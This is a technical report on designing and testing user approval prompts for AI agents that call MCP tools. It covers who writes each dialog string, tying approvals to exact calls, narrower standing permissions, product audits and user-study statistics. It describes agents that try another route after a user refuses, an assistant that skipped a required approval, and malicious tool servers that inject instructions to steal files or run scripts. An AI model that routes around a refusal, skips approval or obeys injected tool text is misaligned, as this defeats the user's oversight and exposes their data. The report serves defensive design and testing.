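Researchers have shown that whoever supplies the text of an approval prompt can make it misdescribe the action. The designer should therefore note who wrote each string in the dialog.

| Text | Author | How to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the effect, warnings, buttons | Application | In the application's own style |
| Server's label | User or employer | In the application's own style |
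| Recipient, amount, file name | Usually the model | Exact value, beside a label the application wrote |
| Tool's name, title and description | Server | In a marked box, with the server's label |
| Reason for the call | Model | In a marked box, closed at first, or left out |
| Passage from a note or ticket | Possibly an outsider | In a marked box, as the model received it |

A recipient's address needs particular care because the application can confirm that the email will go to this exact address, but not that the address belongs to the auditors.

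A box helps only if the text inside can't imitate the text outside. The application should display supplied text without formatting, images or working links, and should limit its length so that it can't push the real details off the screen. Model Context Protocol (MCP) similarly recommends that clients make web addresses in elicitation requests clickable only in the field meant for one. Argument names are a less obvious risk, because a tool could name an argument "Verified by". ASU puts these names in a separate section and adds the same prefix to each, so that none can pass for one of the application's own labels. MCP's Python SDK forwards a server's elicitation message unchanged, so the host application has to apply these restrictions itself.

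*Approve What, Exactly?* compares an agent's own description of a call with a card that ASU builds from the call itself. Fifteen language models acted as approvers and judged the same 23 attacks in both forms. They refused 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they read the card, compared with none when they read the description, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text that only the card showed.

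Showing the agent's explanation on the card, in a box marked as untrusted, made almost no difference to these models. But with the explanation on the card, a simulated user programmed to believe the agent let through 54% of attacks, the same share as when the agent wrote the whole prompt. Removing the explanation cut that to 5%. Real people presumably fall somewhere between the models and this simulated user, but nobody has tested them. Leaving the explanation out is safer, because the prompt already shows what the call will do.

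### Long values, hidden characters and small screens

ASU follows several rules that any application could copy. It shortens long values but adds a button to expand them and a warning that part is hidden. It replaces a run of blank characters with a marker showing how many there are, and makes other invisible characters visible. It puts values in quotation marks and shows their type, so that two different calls never produce the same card. It also lists every recipient in the heading, including anyone who would get a blind copy.

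Some of these rules need adjusting. A list of 40 email recipients won't fit in a heading, so the prompt should give the total and list the outside addresses first. Escaping every character outside the English alphabet would make a Korean colleague's name unreadable. Invisible characters also have proper uses, for example in Persian spelling, so the application should mark them in addresses, file names and commands but not in ordinary prose.

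On a phone, the prompt should show the effect, the recipient and the server on the first screen. The approve button can then go below them, so the user has to pass them to reach it. A notification on a locked phone usually has room for only a line or two, so it should open the full prompt and have no approve button.

Terminals are harder because the agent's output and the application's prompt appear in the same stream of text. Weng considers a pure terminal on a shared machine the weakest place to ask for approval. The application should strip any supplied text of control codes that move the cursor or change colours. For the riskiest calls, it can ask in a separate window or on the user's phone. In ASU's tests, asking on a phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted dialog on the same computer, but the tests didn't include tampering with the computer's display, which is when a phone should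 help.

Screen readers generally don't announce colours, typefaces or borders, so a box that only looks different won't separate supplied text for a blind user. The prompt needs the words "Text from Meeting notes" before the passage and "End of text from Meeting notes" after it. The reading order should match the order on screen, and the keyboard focus should start at the heading, not on the approve button. Similar letters from different alphabets can also sound alike, so a warning about a look-alike address has to be in words.

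### When the approve button should start working

In 2025, Cursor sometimes showed its approval prompt before the tool's name had loaded. *Tool calls flash 'Call MCP Tool' before becoming the actual tool instance*, a report on a September build, describes a generic prompt that appeared for a few hundred milliseconds. Its buttons seemed to do nothing until the real tool replaced it.

The October build could leave the generic name in place for longer. According to *"MCP Tool" instead of the actual tool name*, the real name usually appeared if the user waited. When it didn't, the user had to decide whether to approve the call without knowing which tool it used. A user with a few dozen tools reported the same problem in *MCP Tool permission misses tool name*. Cursor's staff explained that the interface was showing a placeholder while the name loaded, and advised waiting before approving. *Missing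 Tool Name in Agent Approval Dialog (Playwright MCP & Browser Automation)* describes a prompt with a blank where the name belonged, although its Run button worked.

The application should keep the approve button inactive until it has filled in the effect, the recipient, the server and the arguments. The refuse button should work from the start, so that the user can only refuse if a detail never loads. The approve button should also stay inactive for a moment after the prompt appears, so that a key the user pressed while typing elsewhere doesn't approve anything. If a detail changes while the prompt is open, the application should close it and show a new one.

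### A poor prompt and a better one

Suppose the agent has found an address for the auditors in the meeting notes and proposes sending the report there through the employer's mail server. A poor prompt might look like this:

```
Send work email

The assistant is sending the quarterly report to the
auditors, as you asked.

[Always allow]   [Allow]   [Cancel]
```

The server wrote the heading and the model wrote the sentence. The dialog would look the same if the report were going to a stranger, or through the notes server under the same title. A better version contains facts the application has checked:

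```
Send an email outside your company?
You can't undo this.

To        accounts@hollis-audit.example
          This address is in Meeting notes but not in
          your request. [Show the note]
Contains  The text of quarterly-report.docx (2,140 words)
Server    Work mail (employer.example)
          Added by your employer
Account   d.moreau@employer.example

[Show everything that will be sent]

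[Don't send]   [Send this email]
```

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| The application's heading replaces the tool's title | Any server can give its tool the title "Send work email" |
| The full address appears, with its source beside it | The employee may know the auditors' real domain, or can check the note |
| The application compares the text with the file | "The quarterly report" was only the model's description |
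| The server's label, domain and ground for trust appear | Two connected servers offer send_message |
| The sending account appears | The server may use a colleague's sign-in |
| The model's sentence is gone | It gave reassurance but no evidence |
| The button names the action | It makes sense on its own, for example in a screen reader |
| "Always allow" is gone | One email to a new address is a poor basis for a lasting permission |

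The line about the notes has moved up from fifth place to sit beside the address it concerns, where it is most useful. The better prompt is about three times as long, which is acceptable for an email that leaves the company but would be tiresome for every calendar entry. The prompt omits the source line when the address comes from the employee's own request.

### What one approval covers

An approval should cover only the call the user saw. To enforce this, the application stores and hashes the complete call before it shows the prompt. After the user approves, it checks the stored facts again and sends the stored call, not a new copy from the model.

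| Covered by the approval | In the example | Check just before sending |
|---|---|---|
| Server identity | Work mail, srv-21c4 | The connection belongs to this server, and its identity record hasn't changed |
| Tool | send_message | The tool's definition is the one the application used for the prompt |
| Arguments | The address and the report's text | Their hash is the same |
| Account | The employee's own | The server hasn't switched accounts, as far as the application can tell |
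| Time and use | 14:05 to 14:20, once | The approval hasn't expired and nobody has used it |

The 15 minutes come from the sample approval in UT Austin's lecture, which also includes a random number that the program accepts only once. If any check fails, the lecture recommends stopping and preparing a new request rather than extending the old approval. Single use matters when a connection breaks after the application sends the email. The application should find out whether the email went out before it asks to try again, because a second attempt might send the report twice.

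Facts outside the call can change too. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a user who approves an invoice payment just before the company blocks the vendor. The call hasn't changed, but the approval no longer authorises it. An application can't recheck everything, so the designer has to choose which facts to recheck for each kind of action, such as whether the employer still permits Work mail to send company reports.

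Some products let the user edit a call before approving it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, as an example. After an edit, the application has to store the new version and recalculate its hash, or the check will compare the call with the version from before the edit.

Toolkits often leave this work to the developer. *Approve What, Exactly?* audits ten toolkits. The researchers could test eight approval mechanisms to see whether a call's arguments stay fixed after approval. Three passed, one passed partly and four failed. OpenAI's Agents SDK rejected a call if its arguments had changed since approval, while LangGraph and Agno ran whatever arguments were in the saved session when it resumed. In five toolkits, an approved call could run again if somebody restored an earlier state of the session.

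*ADR-132* (2026), a design decision from the web publishing system TYPO3, records that the system's agent software tied an approval to the reviewed call on one screen but not on another. If the software failed to save who had approved a call, it logged a warning and ran the call anyway. A developer can avoid both faults by putting the checks in the code that every screen must use to send calls, and by making that code refuse to send a call if it couldn't record the approval.

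Refusals need a scope as well. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents look for another way when a user denies a request. If the employee refuses to let the agent send the report to the new address through Work mail, the agent may propose sending it through the notes server instead. For the rest of the task, the application should block the agent from sending that content to that recipient through any server.

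### Standing approvals

A standing approval means fewer prompts, but it also covers calls the user hasn't seen. Many products offer it for a whole tool. If the employee chose "always allow" for Work mail's send_message, the agent could later send any text to any address.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that an application could learn such permissions, for example by approving web searches automatically once a user has always approved them. Salerno and colleagues disagree, arguing that repeated clicks may reflect tiredness or a deadline and shouldn't by themselves count as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future. Their view fits the evidence on habituation better. An application could still count the clicks and offer a rule, as long as the user creates it deliberately.

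The rule also has to match the right calls. In *MCP Allowlist not working*, a Cursor user had allowed tools under names that included the server's name, but later requests omitted it, so Cursor found no match and asked for approval every time. The repeated prompts were annoying but safe, whereas storing a rule without the server's name is unsafe.

ASU's standing approvals fix every argument except those the user allows to vary within a limit, such as an amount up to a maximum. Recipients, accounts, files and web addresses are always fixed. Each approval applies to one tool in one session, with an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. In simulations where an agent tried to send something to a new recipient, offering these approvals cut the agent's success rate from 20% to zero when the user was fairly attentive. The rate rose from 30% to 70% when the user was careless, because one click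 also approved the later uses.

### How ConLeash turns a decision into a rule

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, present ConLeash, a program that checks MCP calls on the user's side. It describes each call by a boundary with four parts:

| Part | Possible values | Emailing a report from the employee's disk |
|---|---|---|
| Input scope, *lᵢ* | One file, its folder, the whole disk, a network or the agent's memory | One file |
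| Output sink, *lₒ* | The same kinds of place | The internet |
| Sensitivity, *τ* | Sensitive or not | Sensitive |
| Effects, *E* | Read, write, delete, run code, start a program | Write |

A new call *φ* falls within an approved boundary *φ′* only if no part of it is broader:

*φ* ⊑ *φ′* ⇔ (*lᵢ* ⊑ *lᵢ′*) ∧ (*lₒ* ⊑ *lₒ′*) ∧ (*τ* ⊑ *τ′*) ∧ (*E* ⊆ *E′*)

The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than". For example, a file is narrower than its folder, and the folder is narrower than the disk.

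A language model sorts the call into the four parts. Ordinary code then compares the result with the user's rules. It blocks the call if the user has prohibited it, runs it if an approved boundary covers it, and asks the user if no rule applies or the closest rules conflict.

When an agent wants to search a file in /project/sales/, ConLeash lets the user allow searches of that file or of the whole folder. If the user picks the folder, later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of /home/ triggers a new one. ConLeash also tracks sensitive data through later steps. If the user has prohibited sending files from outside /project/ to external recipients, the agent can't get around this by compressing such a file and emailing the archive.

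Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of calls to tools from 13 MCP servers. It let 98.3% of the harmless calls run and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond the user's permission. These figures mainly show that ConLeash applies its own definitions consistently, because a language model generated the sequences and the researchers derived the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's procedure. It got every call right in 96.1% of the sequences that used one server and 82.6% of those that used several. Some errors were unnecessary prompts that arose when the language model classed two similar calls differently.

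The team also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary (95.5%), while an ordinary "always allow" caught none. Claude Code's auto mode caught 2.1%, but it is designed to detect dangerous actions, not departures from an earlier permission. ConLeash's main delay comes from the language model, which takes 4.69 seconds to classify a call, while the comparison with the rules takes about 8 milliseconds. Li and colleagues expect that storing earlier classifications would remove most of the wait.

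In a study of ConLeash, 16 people used both it and a conventional prompt. At the start, 13 admitted to choosing "always allow" just to make prompts go away. Participants gave a lasting but limited permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and a lasting permission for the whole tool in 13.3% of their decisions with the conventional prompt. Under ConLeash, 41.9% of calls ran without a prompt because earlier decisions allowed them. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash. It also enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote in their own words. One that it couldn't interpret was "don't touch my photos".

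This is good evidence that people will use narrower permissions if the prompt offers them. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the published results show which kinds of permission people chose, not how many unwanted calls they refused. A researcher also supervised each session by video, which may have made participants more careful and more favorable to the new design.

### What the server's identity adds to a boundary

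Li and colleagues argue that "tool identity is a poor proxy for security risk". They are right that a tool's name is a poor guide to its risk, since the same search tool can look through one folder or a whole disk. But their threat model includes only faulty or overly permissive servers, not malicious ones, which an application can't rule out when it connects to servers by unknown authors.

In the quarterly report example, Work mail and the notes server would both send sensitive text to the internet, so their calls have the same four-part boundary. Limiting the rule to the auditors' address wouldn't separate them either, because both calls name that address. Under Li and colleagues' definition of the boundary, a rule the employee created while using Work mail could therefore also allow the notes server to take the report. The definition leaves out the server that carries out the call, even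 though that server also receives the data.

ConLeash also depends on the server describing its tools accurately, because its language model classifies a call from the arguments and the tool's specification, which the server wrote. The counterfeit Postmark server would have passed this check, because the hidden copy of each email appeared in neither the arguments nor the specification.

Adding the server's identity as a fifth part would solve the first problem. A rule would cover a call only if the call went to exactly the same server and none of its other parts was broader than the rule's. A user who has two servers for the same job would see an extra prompt. This change wouldn't expose a dishonest server, but it would keep that server from using a permission meant for another one.

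ASU's approvals include a time limit, which ConLeash's rule language cannot express. A rule that combines the two approaches might read "Work mail may send files from the audit folder to hollis-audit.example until 31 December". The application should list such rules where the user can delete them, and suspend a rule if the server's identity record changes.

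## Checking a finished interface: product reviews and tests with users

A team can follow every rule about prompts and permissions and still ship a product that names the wrong server or doesn't ask for approval. Someone has to use the finished application to find these faults. Outside reviewers have done this with several commercial agents, but they mostly checked whether the agent asked for approval and whether attacks succeeded, so a team that wants to know whether its prompts name the right server will need to run its own tests.

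### Agents that didn't ask

Michael and Roesner compared the 21 proposed systems in their review with five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent), ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and OpenAI's Codex. They tried the products in late May and early June 2026. For each, they opened a new account, looked through the menus, and granted a small permission, such as access to a test Gmail account or a local folder. They then requested tasks under every available setting, withdrew the permission, and checked whether the agent had lost access.

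Claude had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even with "Needs approval" selected. The browser's log showed that the application had marked the call as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. They believe a language model was reviewing calls in the user's place, and they found no way to turn this off except by blocking the tool.

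A draft does little harm, since it stays in the mailbox and the user had asked for it, but someone who selects "Needs approval" expects a prompt.

ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail there without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to do the same thing locally. The chat mode, by contrast, asked before every action that had a permission setting, and users could not approve anything in advance. In Claude Cowork, an old session kept its access to a folder even though the permission dialog suggested that starting a new task would end that access.

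Michael and Roesner don't report whether any prompt named the server. They gave each agent access to little more than one account or folder, so there was little chance of confusing one server with another. The research proposals they reviewed don't fill this gap either, because only six of the 21 treat the makers of outside tools as possible attackers.

They also summarise a review of 18 web agents that Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang presented in April 2026. Zhang and Wang found overly coarse permissions and missing or deceptive options for withdrawing them. They also found that the permission a user chose on the screen could differ from the one that took effect. The summary doesn't mention server names.

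*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* covers a different set of 21, all products, as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen showed approval prompts while the agent worked. None let users label data or tool results by trust level, although eight research papers had proposed ways to do so. Probably none of the 21 had a prompt that showed which server supplied an address.

### Seven clients and four attacks

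In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested seven applications that connect to MCP servers. In November 2025 they connected each one to a malicious test server on an isolated machine and made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. The server's tool descriptions were written to make the agent do one of four other things: read private files, log the user's other tool calls, display a misleading link, or download and run a script.

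"Safe" in the table means the attack failed, and "partial" means it worked only with warnings or limits. The last two columns show how much of a call's arguments the user could see and whether the application warned about risky operations.

| Client and version | Private files | Logging | Misleading link | Script | Arguments visible | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop 0.14.4 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe | Partial | Yes |
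| Claude Code 2.0.25 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe | Partial | Partial |
| Cursor 1.6.45 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Low | No |
| Cline 3.34.0 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | High | Yes |
| Continue 1.2.10 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe | Partial | Partial |
| Gemini CLI 0.9.0 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe | Partial | Partial |
| Langflow 1.7 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial | Low | Partial |

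Huang and colleagues call Claude Desktop and Cline the most secure of the seven and Cursor the most vulnerable. Cursor's ranking is clear enough for the version tested. Cline is harder to rank because it recognised and explained the attempt to read private files but ran a remote script when told to.

Much of the protection came from the language model rather than the application around it. Claude Desktop, for example, had no check on tool descriptions, but its model refused the malicious instructions. The clients didn't all use the same model, so the table compares combinations of client and model. Clients and models have both changed a good deal in the year since, so these ratings are not a sound basis for choosing a product today.

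The column on arguments is the most relevant to approval prompts, but Cline's "high" rating there conflicts with the first paper's own definitions, under which a dialog that needs scrolling rates "partial". *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, reports that users of Claude Desktop and Cline had to scroll sideways to see long values in full. In the companion paper's demonstration, the stolen data was in the hidden part of the dialog.

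Server names weren't among the six features that Huang and colleagues rated. A client could therefore get the top mark in every category without showing the user which server would receive a call.

### What five products show

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes a sample approval prompt for a shell command. The prompt shows a heading, a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and options to approve once, approve similar commands from now on, switch to auto mode, or refuse. On most prompts, including those for MCP tools, users can attach a comment when they approve or refuse. The documentation doesn't show what an MCP prompt looks like, so readers can't tell from it whether the server's name appears there.

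Permission rules do include the server's name. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that this is the name configured in Claude Code. Whoever adds a server with Anthropic's command enters its name and address, so the server doesn't supply the name itself, though the name may come from a shared project file.

In Claude Code, a rule that allows MCP tools must name one server. Claude Code ignores a rule that allows every tool on every server but accepts one that blocks them all, which is sensible because only the allowing rule could let an unknown server act. It also offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can display everything the new rule would allow.

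Anthropic explains that when Claude Code loads a settings file, it skips any MCP rule that specifies a tool's arguments. An employee who saves a permission for Work mail's send_message tool can therefore limit it to that server, but not to messages sent to the auditors' address.

The table adds four other products. Their rows rest on dated observations by reviewers and users, and "unconfirmed" marks what those observations leave open.

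| Product | Server's name in the prompt | Source of the name | Arguments | Standing options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (documentation covering version 2.1.290) | Unconfirmed | In rules, the person who configured the server | Shown in full in the sample for a shell command; unconfirmed for MCP | "Don't ask again", tied to one server |
| Claude, in a browser (June 2026) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Always allow, needs approval or blocked |
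| ChatGPT, chat mode (June 2026) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None found |
| Codex (June 2026) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Automatic review, off at first, for every tool in the session |
| Cursor (August 2026) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Shown again from version 3.15.12, according to a user | A list of allowed tools |

Developers who build their own approval prompts often already have the server's name. The kit from Qoder, another coding agent, gives the developer's approval function the call's arguments and a tool name that includes the server's label, as in mcp__orders__read_order. A prompt that displays only "read_order" omits that label. Anthropic's kit also lets a server mark a tool as requiring user interaction, and the kit then asks the user even if an earlier rule allows the call.

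### An audit with harmless servers

Anyone who can write a short program can fill in the empty column. The tester needs two small servers, Test A and Test B, which each offer a tool that accepts a line of text. The servers do nothing with the text except add it to their own logs:

```
14:05:22   Test B   save_note   text = "audit 7"
```

The tester uses a spare account on a machine with no private data, gives every call a different number, and takes a screenshot of each prompt before answering. The tester then compares the server shown in the screenshot with the server whose log contains the call. If they differ, the application fails, even if the request reached the server the tester intended. If the tester asks for Test A but the model picks Test B, the application passes as long as the prompt correctly shows Test B, because the user had a fair chance to refuse.

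In a preliminary check based on Michael and Roesner's findings, the tester sets one tool to require approval, requests a call, and confirms that the log is empty before clicking anything. This needs many repetitions because an agent may ask for approval one time and not the next. If an application skips one prompt in ten at random, ten attempts reveal the fault about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and reaching 95% takes 29 attempts.

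| Test | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate tool names | Connects both servers, calls save_note on each, then reverses their order in the configuration and repeats | The prompt names the server whose log records the call, every time; or the application rejects the duplicate and names both servers |
| Look-alike name | Approves "test-notes" permanently, then adds a different server called "test_notes" | The application points out the similar name, and the old approval doesn't cover the new server |
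| Changed command | Approves a server, closes the application, and makes the same entry start a different script | The new script doesn't start until the user has seen the old and new commands and agreed |
| Long argument | Sends 5,000 characters with a distinctive word at the end | The prompt says that part is hidden, the user can read all of it before approving, and the server's name stays in view |
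| Gateway | Connects only a gateway that forwards calls to Test A or Test B | The prompt names the gateway and warns that it may pass data on; any name behind it is marked as the gateway's claim |
| Sub-agent | Has the main agent delegate the call to a sub-agent | The call triggers the same prompt as a direct call and names the same server, with the sub-agent shown separately |

Reversing the order matters in the duplicate test because an application that always picks the first server would otherwise pass half of it by luck, as Cursor would have with its old routing fault. Both servers should also accept the same arguments, so that a misdirected call succeeds instead of producing an error that reveals the mistake.

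For the changed command, each script should write the time to a file when it starts. Without that file, the tester can't tell whether the application asked before or after running the new script. A stricter version of the test keeps the command the same but changes the script's contents. Many applications will probably fail this test, since it requires them to store a hash of the file.

The tester should try the long argument again in a narrow window, given the sideways scrolling that Huang and colleagues describe. The tester should also send a short value that ends in a dozen blank lines, to see whether the approve button moves while the server's name scrolls out of sight.

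In the gateway test, a gateway can report "Test A" but forward the call to Test B. The application can't detect this, so the tester shouldn't fail the application for displaying "Test A" as the gateway's claim.

Before testing a call made by a sub-agent, it helps to write down who is acting at every level. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels: the user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, the sub-agent and the tool's endpoint. The prompt doesn't need to display all five. But if the tester can't work out from the prompt and the application's history which server acted, and through which agent, an employee investigating a mistake won't be able to either. Salerno and colleagues found that people care about being able to check afterwards what happened, so the tester should also compare the history with the servers' logs.

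In the last step, the tester withdraws every permission and repeats one call per server, both in a new session and in an old one reopened from the history. In June, Claude Cowork would have passed in the new session and failed in the old one. The tester should record the application's version number and the date with the results, and repeat the audit after each major update.

### Simulated users

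The audit shows whether the prompt is accurate. Comparing several accurate designs takes more work, but a team can do some of it without recruiting anyone. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for such comparisons. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* lists the paper for a security conference in May 2027.

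Janus combines an agent whose method of handling permissions researchers can swap out with a system that runs the tests automatically. Brigham and colleagues built six methods that involve the user to different degrees, and tried them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input made a large difference to privacy and security, but no method was best in every case. Help from a language model could reduce the effort of deciding, and tired users changed the results enough that designers have to plan for them. Yan adds that one of the six methods turned a single decision into a broader rule, which could suit one case and be wrong for the next.

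A team testing server names could borrow the arrangement, keeping the tasks, servers and simulated users the same and changing only the prompt. One simulated user might approve everything, another might refuse whenever the server doesn't fit the task, and a third might start out careful and stop checking after 20 prompts. The test would show how many prompts each design produces and which wrong calls never trigger one. It would also take little enough effort to repeat with every release.

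Testing with simulated users can't show whether people notice the server's name. A simulated user may check the server because a programmer programmed it to, or because it runs on a language model that processes every word it receives. Designs that pass this stage still need a test with people.

### A test with people

Suppose a team wants to compare its present prompt, which shows the server in small type at the bottom, with a new one that puts the server's name, "Work mail" or "Meeting notes", beneath the recipient. The team randomly assigns each participant to one of the two prompts. Each person plays an employee with the three servers from the quarterly report example and a short page of company rules, such as "Reports for outsiders go through Work mail only". The agent works through a morning's tasks and asks for approval 40 times.

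In three of the 40 calls, the agent has picked the wrong server. For example, it proposes sending the report through Meeting notes, with a tool titled "Send work email". The title suggests an email server, but the application's own line correctly names Meeting notes, so a participant who reads that line can catch the error. The team shouldn't plant prompts whose server line is false, because even careful readers would fail them. Such prompts should be found in the audit instead.

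Several details decide whether the result means anything:

- The agent follows a script, so that everyone sees the same calls. Yan fixed the handling of each action in advance for the same reason, so that a classifier's mistakes couldn't affect the comparison.
- Many of the 37 ordinary calls go to Meeting notes for good reasons. Otherwise people would learn that this name always means trouble.
- The first wrong call comes after at least 15 ordinary ones, when people have settled into a rhythm.
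- Participants have something else to do, such as checking figures against a deadline. Salerno and colleagues found that supervision varies with perceived risk, trust, time and tiredness, and a quiet room with nothing to do but read prompts removes most of that.
- The instructions describe a study of an office assistant and don't mention servers. The team explains the purpose afterwards, and no real messages or accounts are involved.

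The team has to wait until the end of the session to ask "Which service will receive this if you approve it?", because asking earlier would teach participants to look for the server. It then shows six of the prompts again and offers the three servers and "I can't tell" as answers. It also asks participants why they refused the calls they did. A participant counts as having noticed a wrong server only if they refused the call and gave the server as a reason.

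These answers separate two problems that look the same in the approval figures. If people can identify the server at the end but approved the wrong calls earlier, they understood the prompt but weren't looking at it, so the team should work on showing fewer prompts. If they can't identify it even when asked, the problem is the wording or layout. Others may name the server that supplied the address instead of the one that will send the email, in which case the prompt needs to distinguish the two more clearly.

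### How many people to recruit

The main result for each participant should be whether they noticed the first wrong server. Results for later wrong servers are less reliable, because a participant who has caught one error starts looking for more.

Suppose the team expects 20% to notice with the present prompt and wants to detect a rise to 45%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the test's power). The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of people in each group:

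*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.325 × 0.675) + 0.84 × √(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.55)]² ÷ (0.45 − 0.20)² ≈ 54

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance, and 0.325 is the average of the two proportions. The team needs 108 people in all, or 120 if it expects to discard one in ten. A more cautious statistical test requires about 62 people per group.

| Rise to detect | People per group |
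|---|---|
| From 20% to 45% | 54 |
| From 20% to 35% | 138 |
| From 20% to 30% | 294 |

With 20 people per group, the size Hossain and colleagues used for their four prompt designs, the team would detect even the largest of these rises only about 39% of the time. If the team missed the rise, it could easily conclude, wrongly, that the new prompt makes no difference.

Counting all three wrong calls per person adds less information than tripling the number of people would, because someone who misses the first call is likely to miss the others. If the correlation between a person's answers is 0.5, then 54 people giving three answers each provide about as much information as 81 people giving one (162 ÷ [1 + 2 × 0.5]).

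### Reading the results

A prompt that frightened people into refusing everything would score perfectly on wrong approvals. The team therefore has to report wrong refusals and time alongside them. These results are invented:

| Measure | Present prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the first wrong server | 11 of 54 (20%) | 24 of 54 (44%) |
| Wrong approvals, all planted calls | 131 of 162 (81%) | 92 of 162 (57%) |
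| Wrong refusals, all ordinary calls | 40 of 1,998 (2%) | 80 of 1,998 (4%) |
| Average time on an ordinary prompt | 4 seconds | 6 seconds |

The share of people who noticed rose by 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 41. This is good evidence that the new prompt helps, but only a rough estimate of how much. It would be a mistake to promise managers that users will now notice twice as many errors.

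The new prompt also has a drawback that the percentages don't show. In the test, three of 40 calls went to the wrong server, but in real use the figure might be one in 1,000. At that rate, users would see four such calls in 4,000, and the new prompt would stop about one more of them than the old prompt. Users would also refuse about 80 more harmless calls and spend more than two extra hours reading.

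The team could avoid much of that drawback by using the new prompt only for calls that send data out of the company. It could then measure again.
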